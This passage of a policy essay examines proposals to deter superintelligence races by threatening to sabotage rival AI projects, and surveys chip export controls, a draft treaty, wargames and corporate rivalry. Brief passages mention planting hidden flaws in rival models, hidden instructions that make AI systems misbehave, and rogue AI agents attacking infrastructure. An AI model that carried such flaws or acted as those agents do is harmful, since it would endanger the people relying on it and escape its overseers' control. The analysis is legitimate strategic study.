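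Arnold adds that at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, often at several sites, so a foreign agency would have many places to watch. Each government would have reason to hide its progress or spread false information about it. Spying could also make matters worse, because agents who can tell how far a rival has got may be able to steal its methods. If each government feared that the other was about to attack its project, both might try to strike first.

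Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers are serious but say that they arise in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and regular talks would reduce them. This is a reasonable defence of the inspections but a less convincing one of the threats, because a government that has publicly promised to attack a certain kind of project will come under pressure to act on a doubtful report.

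Abecassis considers the argument by Hendrycks and his co-authors circular. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a government cannot credibly threaten to attack whenever a rival crosses a line if it needs inspections to know that the rival has crossed it. The government could threaten to attack something else until the rival let inspectors in, but Abecassis compares this to blackmail and expects countries to resist it.

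In their essay, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest as a partial answer that governments could begin with ordinary spying and add inspections later. They describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. If Arnold is right, however, spying works much better for China than for the United States. He thinks American companies are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, which have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance, although Chinese firms reveal a lot by publishing their models. China might therefore have good evidence when it threatens American projects, while the United States would have to guess about Chinese ones.

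### The ability to disrupt

Frontier AI is fairly exposed to sabotage today. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier systems require hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. They think powerful countries could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined rival, which could resume training from a saved version. He cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that successfully damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but, he says, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In the crisis exercises he has seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed development in both countries but never halted it. He admits that this is a limited sample.

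A delay could still protect the country that causes it, as long as its own work continues at full speed. If the leader is six months ahead and sabotage halves its pace, the follower will catch up in a year. If each side halves the other's pace, the leader stays as far ahead as before. Sabotage would therefore do most to prevent a monopoly when the follower's own project was well protected, but MAIM requires both sides' projects to be vulnerable.

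Sabotage could also make a country afraid to use its own AI. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have done so. American commanders would then hesitate to rely on the models in a war, and it could be very difficult to prove that a model had no such flaw. This might delay an American advantage even if the models kept improving.

AI projects may not remain vulnerable to sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers could disperse their training or move it to protected facilities. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would take time and money that a rival would rather spend on AI. Their argument is strong when applied to a country in a close race, but a government that expected to need protection in five years could start building it now.

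### A believable threat

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the target of sabotage could deter the saboteur by threatening to retaliate. They note that the United States said in its 2018 review of nuclear policy that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders would have to consider this before attacking an American AI project, especially if they planned to fire missiles at a data centre. They might fear the probable war more than the possibility that the United States would build a superintelligence.

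Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, but this leaves the objection largely unanswered, because the objection concerns retaliation by the target. They also say that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can identify the saboteur. But anonymity would undermine another part of their plan, in which minor attacks warn a rival that it has gone too far. A laboratory that suffered an unexplained failure might blame its own engineers or the wrong country. To deliver the warning, the saboteur has to let the victim know who acted and why, which gives up much of the protection of secrecy.

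The saboteur's leaders would also have to be willing to act. Delaney sees a strong strategic case for sabotage if China expects to lose its independence, but he thinks a government may find it hard to begin. Countries already accept cyberattacks as part of their rivalry, but missile strikes on another country's civilian data centres are far outside current norms. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American leaders might assume it was bluffing. But he thinks attacks on AI infrastructure would seem much less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

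Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to be less hesitant. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, and norms can change. As they point out, mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But by the time it became thinkable, two countries had built large nuclear arsenals and everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If governments needed a similar demonstration of superintelligence, it might come too late for sabotage to prevent a monopoly.

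Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive", and warned that a government with poor intelligence might attack too soon and set off an escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercion comes from the country that seeks total dominance, so its rivals would be acting in self-defence. This is plausible if the country is seeking dominance, but its rivals would be judging that for themselves. Israel called its attack on Osirak self-defence, but the Security Council condemned it. An American government that believed it was building AI for medicine and commerce would probably treat sabotage as aggression.

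Two of the RAND critics have since turned to alternatives that do not rely on threats of sabotage. Mazarr did so in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, and Mueller did so with Frelinger in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026).

### Assurance for those who comply

False alarms risk an unnecessary war, and they also weaken deterrence, because a threat is much less effective if complying with it does not bring safety. In the example of the project worth 100 points, a country that expected successful sabotage to do 50 points of extra damage would give up once the sabotage was more than 60 per cent likely to work. Now suppose that, if it gave up, there was still a 30 per cent chance that a rival would mistake its ordinary data centres for a secret project and do the same 50 points of damage. The country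 would then expect to lose 15 points by complying, and would give up only if sabotage was more than 70 per cent likely to work.

The measures that Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend would help somewhat, especially learning to recognise consumer services, but the chips that run those services could also run automated research.

Security against theft is also ambiguous. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a rival that fortified its AI projects while refusing to negotiate would confirm its belligerent intentions. But AI companies also have to protect their models from criminals and terrorists, and the same security keeps out foreign intelligence services. A company that took every sensible precaution could look to a rival government as though it were preparing to break out.

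Even if the United States reached an understanding with China, it could still face attacks from Russia. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might even prefer war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' work.

A compliant country also needs some assurance that its rival will hold back. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably agree to limit its own, and that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary governments would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop cheating. They see the threat of sabotage as a way to enforce such a bargain, and MAIM as a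 path towards international agreements.

### Earlier red lines

Abecassis agrees with Hendrycks and his co-authors that countries will act if a rival develops AI without limits. He would keep deterrence but base the red line on the equipment needed to build an AI rather than on what the AI can do. Governments might, for example, forbid one another to produce the most advanced chips or gather large numbers of them in one place.

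This would make the first three conditions easier to meet. A count of chips is more definite than a judgement about how much research a machine is doing, chip factories and large data centres are hard to hide, and a country that lost them would take a long time to replace them. But everyone would lose some of the benefits of advanced AI. Abecassis says the aim would be to prevent advanced AI development altogether, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter only the most dangerous forms of it.

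The two positions are closer than this suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if automated research proved too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, inspections could help countries commit to earlier ones with a wider margin of safety. They do not say where those earlier lines should be. A country whose AI industry was already building huge data centres might also find early limits harder to accept than a ban on something nobody had yet done.

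### Protective actions in MIRI's draft treaty

The idea of enforcing an agreed limit on AI by force predates MAIM. Abecassis recalls that in 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In November 2025 Abecassis and three colleagues published a draft treaty that sets out a legal procedure for such enforcement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains the text article by article.

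The treaty bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the computation that went into DeepSeek's R1. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has recently been falling by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a developer could achieve the same result with a twenty-seventh of the computation, and a fixed limit would no longer prevent much.

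Enforcement begins with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to other ways of disrupting a project. The draft calls these further measures "protective actions" and connects them to a procedure for settling disputes:

1. A member that suspects a violation notifies the country concerned and the treaty's Executive Council. That country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
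2. If the explanation is not good enough, the member can ask the Council for help, including a challenge inspection. If the Council approves one, the country must admit inspectors within 24 hours.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend that members take protective actions.

A member can use the same procedure to complain that another has misused protective actions. MAIM in its simplest form has no such procedure, because each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. Under the treaty, a country would know the limit in advance, could defend itself against a false accusation and would have grounds for complaint if someone attacked it anyway. These protections would provide much of the assurance that MAIM lacks.

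The procedure would work less well against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. They would be the Council's first members, and a challenge inspection requires consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this by giving both countries all the data that the treaty's technical body collects, so that each can check on the other independently. But if one concluded that the other was cheating and the Council deadlocked, that country would still have to decide alone whether to threaten a nuclear-armed rival.

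Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to offer other countries security and access to AI if they join the treaty, and to suppress dangerous projects in countries that stay out. Those countries would be less able to retaliate than either power, which makes the threat against them more believable. But they would never have agreed to the ban, and their governments could regard protective actions as coercion by two great powers, much as the RAND critics regarded MAIM.

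Protective actions might also have to come quickly. Scher and colleagues' proposal would let countries keep their existing chips under supervision so that people could continue using today's AI. A country that expelled the inspectors could therefore begin a forbidden training run almost at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that if members instead scrapped their chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would give other countries much more time to try everything short of force.

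## What governments have done and rehearsed

No government is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop it. The United States and China have instead used trade to put pressure on each other. Their conduct can be compared with what former officials and analysts have recommended in crisis exercises, where the danger was fictional but much more urgent.

### American controls on chips

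In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, rather than just stay a couple of generations ahead as it had before. On 7 October the Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the fastest AI chips and the machines for making them.

The department said China used such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. Fear of Chinese AI was a motive from the start, but the department presented AI as a component of weapons and surveillance, not as a future AGI. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until almost two months later. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, traces the policy partly to researchers who wanted to prevent the misuse of AI in general by controlling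 compute, and who came to focus on China as an authoritarian state that might reach AGI first.

The 2022 rule covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia kept the calculating speed, slowed the connections, and sold the resulting A800 and H800 in China. A year later the department dropped the connection-speed test, which brought both chips under the rule. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates far more slowly but has fast memory, so it is better suited to running a finished model than to training one.

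| Date | American measure | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest AI chips and chipmaking machines | Weapons, military decisions and human rights abuses | Nvidia sold modified chips |
| October 2023 | Limits that covered the modified chips | Closing loopholes | Nvidia designed the H20 |
| December 2024 | Controls on advanced memory; 140 more organisations blacklisted | Slowing China's production of chips for weapons and AI | China banned exports of three materials to the United States |
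| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing of AI chips and the most powerful closed models | Keeping AI that could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction from adversaries | The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers | Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge; the administration relented in July |
| January 2026 | Sales of the much faster H200 allowed case by case | American jobs and revenue, with safeguards for national security | China discouraged purchases |

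The January 2025 rule most closely reflected the fear described in the argument, since it restricted AI models themselves because of what they might enable a rival to do. It never took full effect. When the administration allowed sales of H20 chips again that summer, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August the government also arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales.

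Nvidia may ship China at most half as many H200 chips as it ships to American customers, which leaves more of them for those customers. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. When they enter the United States for testing, the government collects a 25 per cent tariff, which raises money from the chips that China buys.

By late 2026 the export controls were looser on paper than in practice. Nvidia could sell the H200 to China under licence, but its August sales forecast assumed no data-centre revenue from the country. The most advanced chips remained off limits.

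It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell legally in China until October 2023. Its success is therefore better evidence of the gap in the first rule than of how well the later, stricter ones work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. The Cairo Review argues that DeepSeek's models show how hard it is to hold Chinese firms back. It also quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, which supports the controls, as saying that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute. Both could be right, since the controls may have kept Chinese firms from catching up without making them fall further behind.

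At an exercise in July 2026, Representative Michael McCaul said that China was three to five months behind in AI and added, "That's not very long, in my judgment" (Defense One, 2026). He was worried about the damage that a model like Anthropic's Mythos could do in the wrong hands. He treated a rival's AI as a weapon and a short lead as a danger, much as the argument predicts.

The controls are the clearest case of a government trying to slow a rival's AI before the feared capability exists. A preventive attack follows the same logic, but the controls kill nobody and officials can reverse them within weeks, so a government that is worried but unsure can choose them much more easily. They also give the rival a grievance, and The Cairo Review warns that they could make Beijing more willing to act against Taiwan.

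### China's countermeasures

In July 2023 China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in chips and military electronics. On 3 December 2024, a day after the American controls on advanced memory, it banned sales of both metals and antimony to the United States. The commerce ministry said it was protecting national security and accused Washington of politicising trade.

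These measures show retaliation more clearly than any fear of American AI. The Cairo Review also describes China's restrictions on rare earths as a response to American controls. Manufacturers need rare earths for the magnets in motors and missiles, and the Review predicted that the restrictions would stop production at electric-vehicle makers and other companies. But China announced its main restrictions on 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so the dispute over chips was at most one cause.

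In October 2025 China went further and mentioned AI directly, saying it would decide case by case whether to supply rare earths for making the most advanced chips or for research on AI with potential military uses. Companies abroad would have needed China's permission to trade some products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. The announcement came ten days after the United States extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of companies already on it.

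Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 per cent. After he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended the new rules until 10 November 2026, and the United States suspended its extension of the blacklist for a year. The rules had been enough of a threat to win China a concession. If China had mainly wanted to slow American AI, it would have had good reason to keep them in force, so it probably valued them more for bargaining.

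More surprisingly, China discouraged its companies from buying the chips that America did offer. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any. The authorities then pressed large technology companies to buy Chinese chips instead. A government that thought a few months would decide the future balance of power should have bought every chip it could get.

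One explanation is that Beijing does not expect AGI soon enough for a few months to matter. Another is that it does not trust the supply of American chips. The United States allowed sales of the H20, stopped them and allowed them again within about three months, so Chinese planners could not assume that sales would continue. This is a commercial version of the commitment problem. The United States might gain from keeping China dependent on its chips, but it can't credibly promise never to exploit that dependence, so China has a reason to accept slower progress while Huawei and other firms improve their own chips.

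Chinese companies have been keener than their government on American chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Purchases like these may reflect a commercial need for faster computers. They are poor evidence that the Chinese state is racing to AGI, especially since it was telling companies to buy less from Nvidia.

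### Complaints about copying

American officials also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation. In April 2025 the House of Representatives' select committee on China reported that DeepSeek had very probably used the technique unlawfully. The committee relied partly on information from OpenAI, a competitor of DeepSeek.

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memorandum that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models through large numbers of proxy accounts. He promised to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation. Most of the work of stopping the copying falls to the companies, which can block accounts and limit what their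 models reveal.

The memorandum has more than one motive. Copying lets a competitor offer a similar product without paying for all of the research, which an American company would object to whatever country the competitor was in. Kratsios also warned that copiers could remove the original model's safeguards. The Cairo Review reports that some of DeepSeek's models lacked protections against helping with biological and other weapons, but that Anthropic had apparently tested them and concluded that they did not pose such a risk. That was in 2025, and a copy of a more capable model could be more dangerous.

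Kratsios conceded that the copies do not match the full performance of the originals. Even so, an official who wants to preserve the lead will see copying as a threat because it shortens the lead. A Chinese official might find this reassuring, since as long as copying is possible, China has less reason to take greater risks to avoid being left behind.

### The Gulf data centres

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, which retaliated against Israel and Gulf states that host American forces. The next day drones hit Amazon's cloud-computing facilities in the region. Amazon said that drones had struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and that a strike near a site in Bahrain had damaged equipment there. The attacks damaged buildings and cut off power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

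Cloud companies guard against accidents by dividing a region into zones, each with its own buildings and power supply. If one zone fails, the others can take over. Amazon had three zones in the Emirates, and the attacks disabled or badly disrupted two of them, so even services designed to survive the loss of one zone failed. Banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing firm Careem reported disruption, and Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

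Fars, a news agency close to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said Iran had targeted the site in Bahrain to find out what part such centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence activities. Amazon does sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Iran's stated concern was therefore how its enemy might be using the computers in the present war, and it didn't claim to be stopping anyone from developing a more powerful AI.

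A government considering a preventive attack must decide whether to start a war now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Iran did not face that decision because it was already at war with the United States, and it was not trying to protect a place in an AI race. The sites belonged to a commercial cloud region that mainly served businesses. Destroying them would hardly have delayed the next frontier model, because American developers train their models mostly in the United States. The sites were also in two small countries without nuclear weapons, so China would face a very different decision if it considered bombing a data centre in Texas.

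The attacks do show that a drone costing tens of thousands of dollars can disable a building that cost hundreds of millions, and that spreading computers among several sites offers limited protection against an enemy who can hit more than one. The attacks also weaken the taboo against such strikes that Delaney described. OpenAI and its partners are building a much larger AI campus in Abu Dhabi. If companies train frontier models there, a future regional war could set back American AI even if nobody attacked for that purpose, and American leaders would then have to judge whether the delay had been the real aim.

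### RAND's exercises

No government has faced a rival on the verge of AGI, so RAND has asked people what they would do in invented situations of this kind. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format of these "Day After AGI" exercises. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, usually playing the president's senior security advisers. They hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options prepared by their fictional staff, and recommend a response. The crisis then develops, usually for the worse, and they make another recommendation.

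By October 2025, RAND had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios. Girven, describing the programme for RAND, counts more than 1,400 hours of play, which works out at about 13 people in each session. He says the goal is to prepare for crises, not to predict them.

#### Two Moonshots

RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

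Predd and colleagues report that participants often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. Participants also considered giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures are meant to speed up domestic AI development, and a government could take them without interfering with Chinese computers.

Participants disagreed about what to do about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about AI threatening humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's. Those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. RAND's summary gives the reasons for this split but not the number of people on each side, so it doesn't show how often participants favoured disruption.

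The participants divided roughly as the payoff tables for an arms race would predict. They had all heard the same intelligence, so a real president's response to such a report might depend heavily on which advisers were present.

#### Cyber Surprise

The Cyber Surprise scenario produced stronger support for sabotage. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter's account of RAND's report, describes six sessions in 2025 with RAND analysts, outside experts and sometimes former senior security officials. In the scenario, China has built LING MAO, an AI system that can analyse, write and repair software, and the flaws that American spies have long used to access Chinese networks begin to disappear.

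Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Others cripple networks in Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points towards Beijing but does not prove that it ordered the attacks. China may have lost control of its system, or someone else may be taking advantage of the confusion.

Many participants wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining American access before it vanished. Others suggested an intelligence operation to obtain the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it" and feared a lasting shift in power that might justify risking retaliation. The account gives no number for "many", so it doesn't show that most participants favoured sabotage.

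The reasoning is close to Fearon's account of preventive war, except that here a defensive measure closed the window. China was repairing its own software, which would normally be reassuring under Jervis's theory, but the repairs also deprived the United States of a way to spy on China and disrupt its systems. A programme that made Chinese hospitals and ministries safer could therefore look like preparation for an attack.

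Participants knew little about what LING MAO could do, or even how far comparable American models had progressed. They were not cautious despite this, probably because, like Begin in 1981, they expected never to get another chance if they waited. Sabotage by computer also looked much cheaper than an air strike. But the United States was already under attack by the scenario's second week, so some support for countermeasures may have been ordinary retaliation.

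RAND has continued to use the scenario. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026, including sessions of Cyber Surprise, though its main subject is loss of control over AI rather than conflict with China.

#### Knowing who attacked

Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND ran four times in 2025, shows that the response to an attack depends heavily on whom people blame. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out.

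Before they knew this, participants in all four sessions discussed whether China might be responsible. They told Smith and colleagues that a Chinese attack would be an act of war and would call for a forceful response to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, however, the United States would immediately need China's help to lock down networks, which it could hardly request while mobilising against China. Participants also said uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour more aggressive responses.

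They did find some measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A government that had taken these steps in advance would be under less pressure to guess who was responsible. The real intrusions by American companies' agents in 2026 make the scenario look less far-fetched than when RAND wrote it.

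RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which American AI was the target. In the games, China exploited public anger in the United States over job losses and AI safety, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign sabotage quickly enough to respond. This difficulty helps a saboteur, but it might also lead a government to blame China for something its own citizens had done.

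### Breakwater and Red Kraken

RAND built a game called Breakwater to examine how likely a preventive attack is more directly than the Day After exercises, which were not designed to measure this. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) says the game explores when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI, how their beliefs about when AGI will arrive affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

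RAND published the design in April 2026 with observations and hypotheses from the first plays. Early games of this kind help identify which considerations move people towards force, but they can't show how often real governments would attack. RAND does not present its observations as settled findings.

Members of the House rehearsed a related danger in July 2026, at the exercise where McCaul spoke. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held the exercise, and the members played the American side against an AI agent that played Beijing. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes ten areas that could come under attack. Five are traditional, such as ports and freight railways. The other five concern AI and include false sensor readings and hidden instructions that trick an AI system into misbehaving.

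Each side distributed tokens among the areas and won any area where it had at least three more than its opponent. In the first move, the Americans spread their defences widely, while the AI agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. Railways and aviation kept working. The exercise was practice in keeping military transport running during a confrontation, and neither side was trying to prevent the other from building AGI. It therefore supports the view that politicians treat AI as a military concern, but is little evidence of whether they would attack to preserve a lead.

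### How far to trust the exercises

Most of the people in these exercises were Americans playing Americans. Current or former US government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency sessions, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. China's decisions were scripted, so a player who recommended sabotaging LING MAO did not have to face a Chinese leader who was free to retaliate unexpectedly. Nobody learned whether Chinese officials in the same position would have been more cautious.

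RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* reports on 26 later games with players from the United States, Europe and Asia. The players saw that adopting AI faster to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could weaken the country's economic and geopolitical position. They found no easy answer, which is some evidence that people don't always choose to race once someone mentions China.

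Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have also taken part in table-top exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a crisis in which criminals exploit an AI model that the players' own government has backed. The officials debated whether to share intelligence only with close partners or more widely, even with potential adversaries. They were facing criminals, and the Americans in Robot Insurgency also wanted China's help once they learned that no state was responsible, so the exercises do not show that Europeans are more cooperative than Americans.

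The format may also encourage bold recommendations. Players have two hours and no time to prepare, and they choose partly from options that the organisers wrote. A president would hear from lawyers, allies and generals, and would face the consequences of the decision. But public anger, fear for their own positions and other pressures that players don't face could push real leaders towards force. The low stakes make the exercises unreliable, but it isn't obvious whether they overstate or understate leaders' willingness to use force.

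The scenarios also assume the most contested part of the argument. In Cyber Surprise, China has made a breakthrough, and in Two Moonshots its leaders have decided to reach AGI within a year. Real officials would first have to decide whether to believe reports of either.

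## How companies act against rival AI developers

Companies already compete over AI, so there is far more evidence about how they treat their rivals than about what a government would do on the eve of AGI. Most of what they do is ordinary competition. But a company that already has a profitable market has an added reason to keep others out, which the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained in 1982.

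### The price of keeping a rival out

In one economic model, an incumbent with a market to itself competes with an entrant for the patent on a new technology, and whichever firm spends more on research gets the patent. Suppose the incumbent earns 100 while alone, and each firm would earn 40 if they competed. The incumbent keeps 100 if it wins the patent and falls to 40 if it loses, so it would pay up to 60. The entrant gets 40 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it would pay up to 40. The incumbent can therefore outbid the entrant, even if it never uses the technology.

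Competition makes the whole market less profitable because firms cut their prices. For example, a monopoly might earn 100, while two competing firms would earn 80 between them. Whenever a monopoly earns more than both competitors would together, the incumbent has a stronger motive to keep the rival out than the rival has to enter.

The result changes if the new technology would displace the incumbent entirely. Suppose the technology is worth 150 to whichever firm controls it, and nobody would buy the old product any more. Each firm would end up with either 150 or nothing, so both would pay up to 150 to win, much more than before.

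| Situation | Incumbent's profit if it wins or loses | Most it would pay | Entrant's profit if it wins or loses | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old product can still compete | 100 or 40 | 60 | 40 or 0 | 40 |
| The new technology displaces the old product | 150 or 0 | 150 | 150 or 0 | 150 |
| Five incumbents already share the market | 16 or 13 each | 3 each | 13 or 0 | 13 |

*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) lists the assumptions behind the original result. For example, the highest spender must be almost certain to win, and the patent must close every other way into the market. Neither is true of frontier AI, where research often disappoints and no patent keeps newcomers out. The incumbent must also be a monopolist. In the last row of the table, where there are already five firms, a sixth would take only a little from each, so each would rather let another pay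 to stop it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closer to this position than to a monopolist's.

*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) showed that uncertainty about research can reverse the result. In the second row, the incumbent keeps earning 100 until somebody succeeds. If no rival is close to succeeding, the incumbent would gain only 50 from its own success, while the entrant would gain 150. The incumbent therefore spends less on research and usually loses. Gilbert replies that this depends on how good the new technology is. He gives plausible examples in which the old product remains a close substitute and the incumbent invests more than twice as much as the entrant.

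A company that expects AI to make its products worthless has a strong reason to develop AI, but no stronger a reason than its challengers have. Only companies that expect their existing business to survive have an extra motive to exclude others.

### Buying a rival to shut it down

An incumbent may not need to win the research race. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that patent rights can be sold. If the entrant can develop the technology more cheaply than the incumbent, it can do so and then sell the incumbent the patent. In the first row of the table, any price between 40 and 60 would suit both.

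Whether the buyer finishes the entrant's product depends partly on how much work remains. Suppose finishing it would cost another 20. The entrant would do so, because it would then earn 40. If the incumbent owned both products, its profit might rise only from 100 to 110, since most buyers of the new product would otherwise have bought the old one, so it would not spend the 20. But it would lose 60 if the entrant finished the product, so it would still buy the project and then abandon it.

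Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for this behaviour among drug companies. They followed more than 16,000 drug projects, begun by over 4,000 companies in the previous 25 years, before and after any change of owner. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer had a drug for the same kind of illness that worked in the same way. Buyers were 23.4 per cent less likely to continue developing overlapping projects than other projects they had bought. Before the purchases, both groups of projects had progressed at about the same rate.

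The difference was concentrated among buyers that had the most to lose because they had few competitors and their own patents still had long to run. Purchases of overlapping projects also clustered just below the value at which American companies had to notify the competition authorities, and buyers ended unusually many of the projects they bought at those prices.

Cunningham and colleagues carefully tested the main innocent explanations for why buyers ended projects. The pattern also appeared when the seller had just one drug, so it can't be explained only by buyers acquiring several projects and keeping the best. Hiring the scientists also seems an unlikely motive, because only 22 per cent of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and they did not become more productive there. The researchers found no sign that the projects were already failing. They conservatively estimate that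 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in their sample, or about 46 to 63 a year, were meant to end a competing project. They could not observe the buyers' motives directly, but the evidence is strong for the drug industry.

These percentages are an unreliable guide to AI. A drug project depends on a patent and years of trials, so its owner can end it for good, whereas AI researchers can resign and start again elsewhere. The largest recent purchase was also meant to develop a product rather than end one. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed to pay $60 billion in shares for the maker of Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and had been training a model jointly with Cursor for months.

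### Refusing, suing and hurrying

A company that cannot buy a rival can refuse to supply it with models, data or computing power. This is a serious threat in AI because competitors rely on one another. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* (2026) relays a report that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres. SpaceX could slow a competitor by ending the arrangement but would give up $15 billion a year.

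A company can also sue a rival. Musk, who helped to found OpenAI, demanded $150 billion from it, alleging that it had abandoned its original non-profit mission. OpenAI argued that he had wanted control of the company himself. A federal jury rejected the case in 2026 because he had filed it too late, so the verdict did not settle who was right. Defending such a case takes up executives' time and may worry investors, whatever the plaintiff's motive.

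Releasing new AI models faster might discourage rivals too, but only under some conditions. Gilbert describes economic models in which the firm with the most accumulated research is certain to win, so a follower that is far behind gives up and the leader can slow down. If discovery is uncertain, a follower has reason to continue, and in some models it spends more than the leader to catch up. Developers only months behind the frontier have mostly kept going, which suggests that they do not regard the outcome as settled.

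### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor lets programmers choose among several companies' models. On 28 August 2026, soon after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service.

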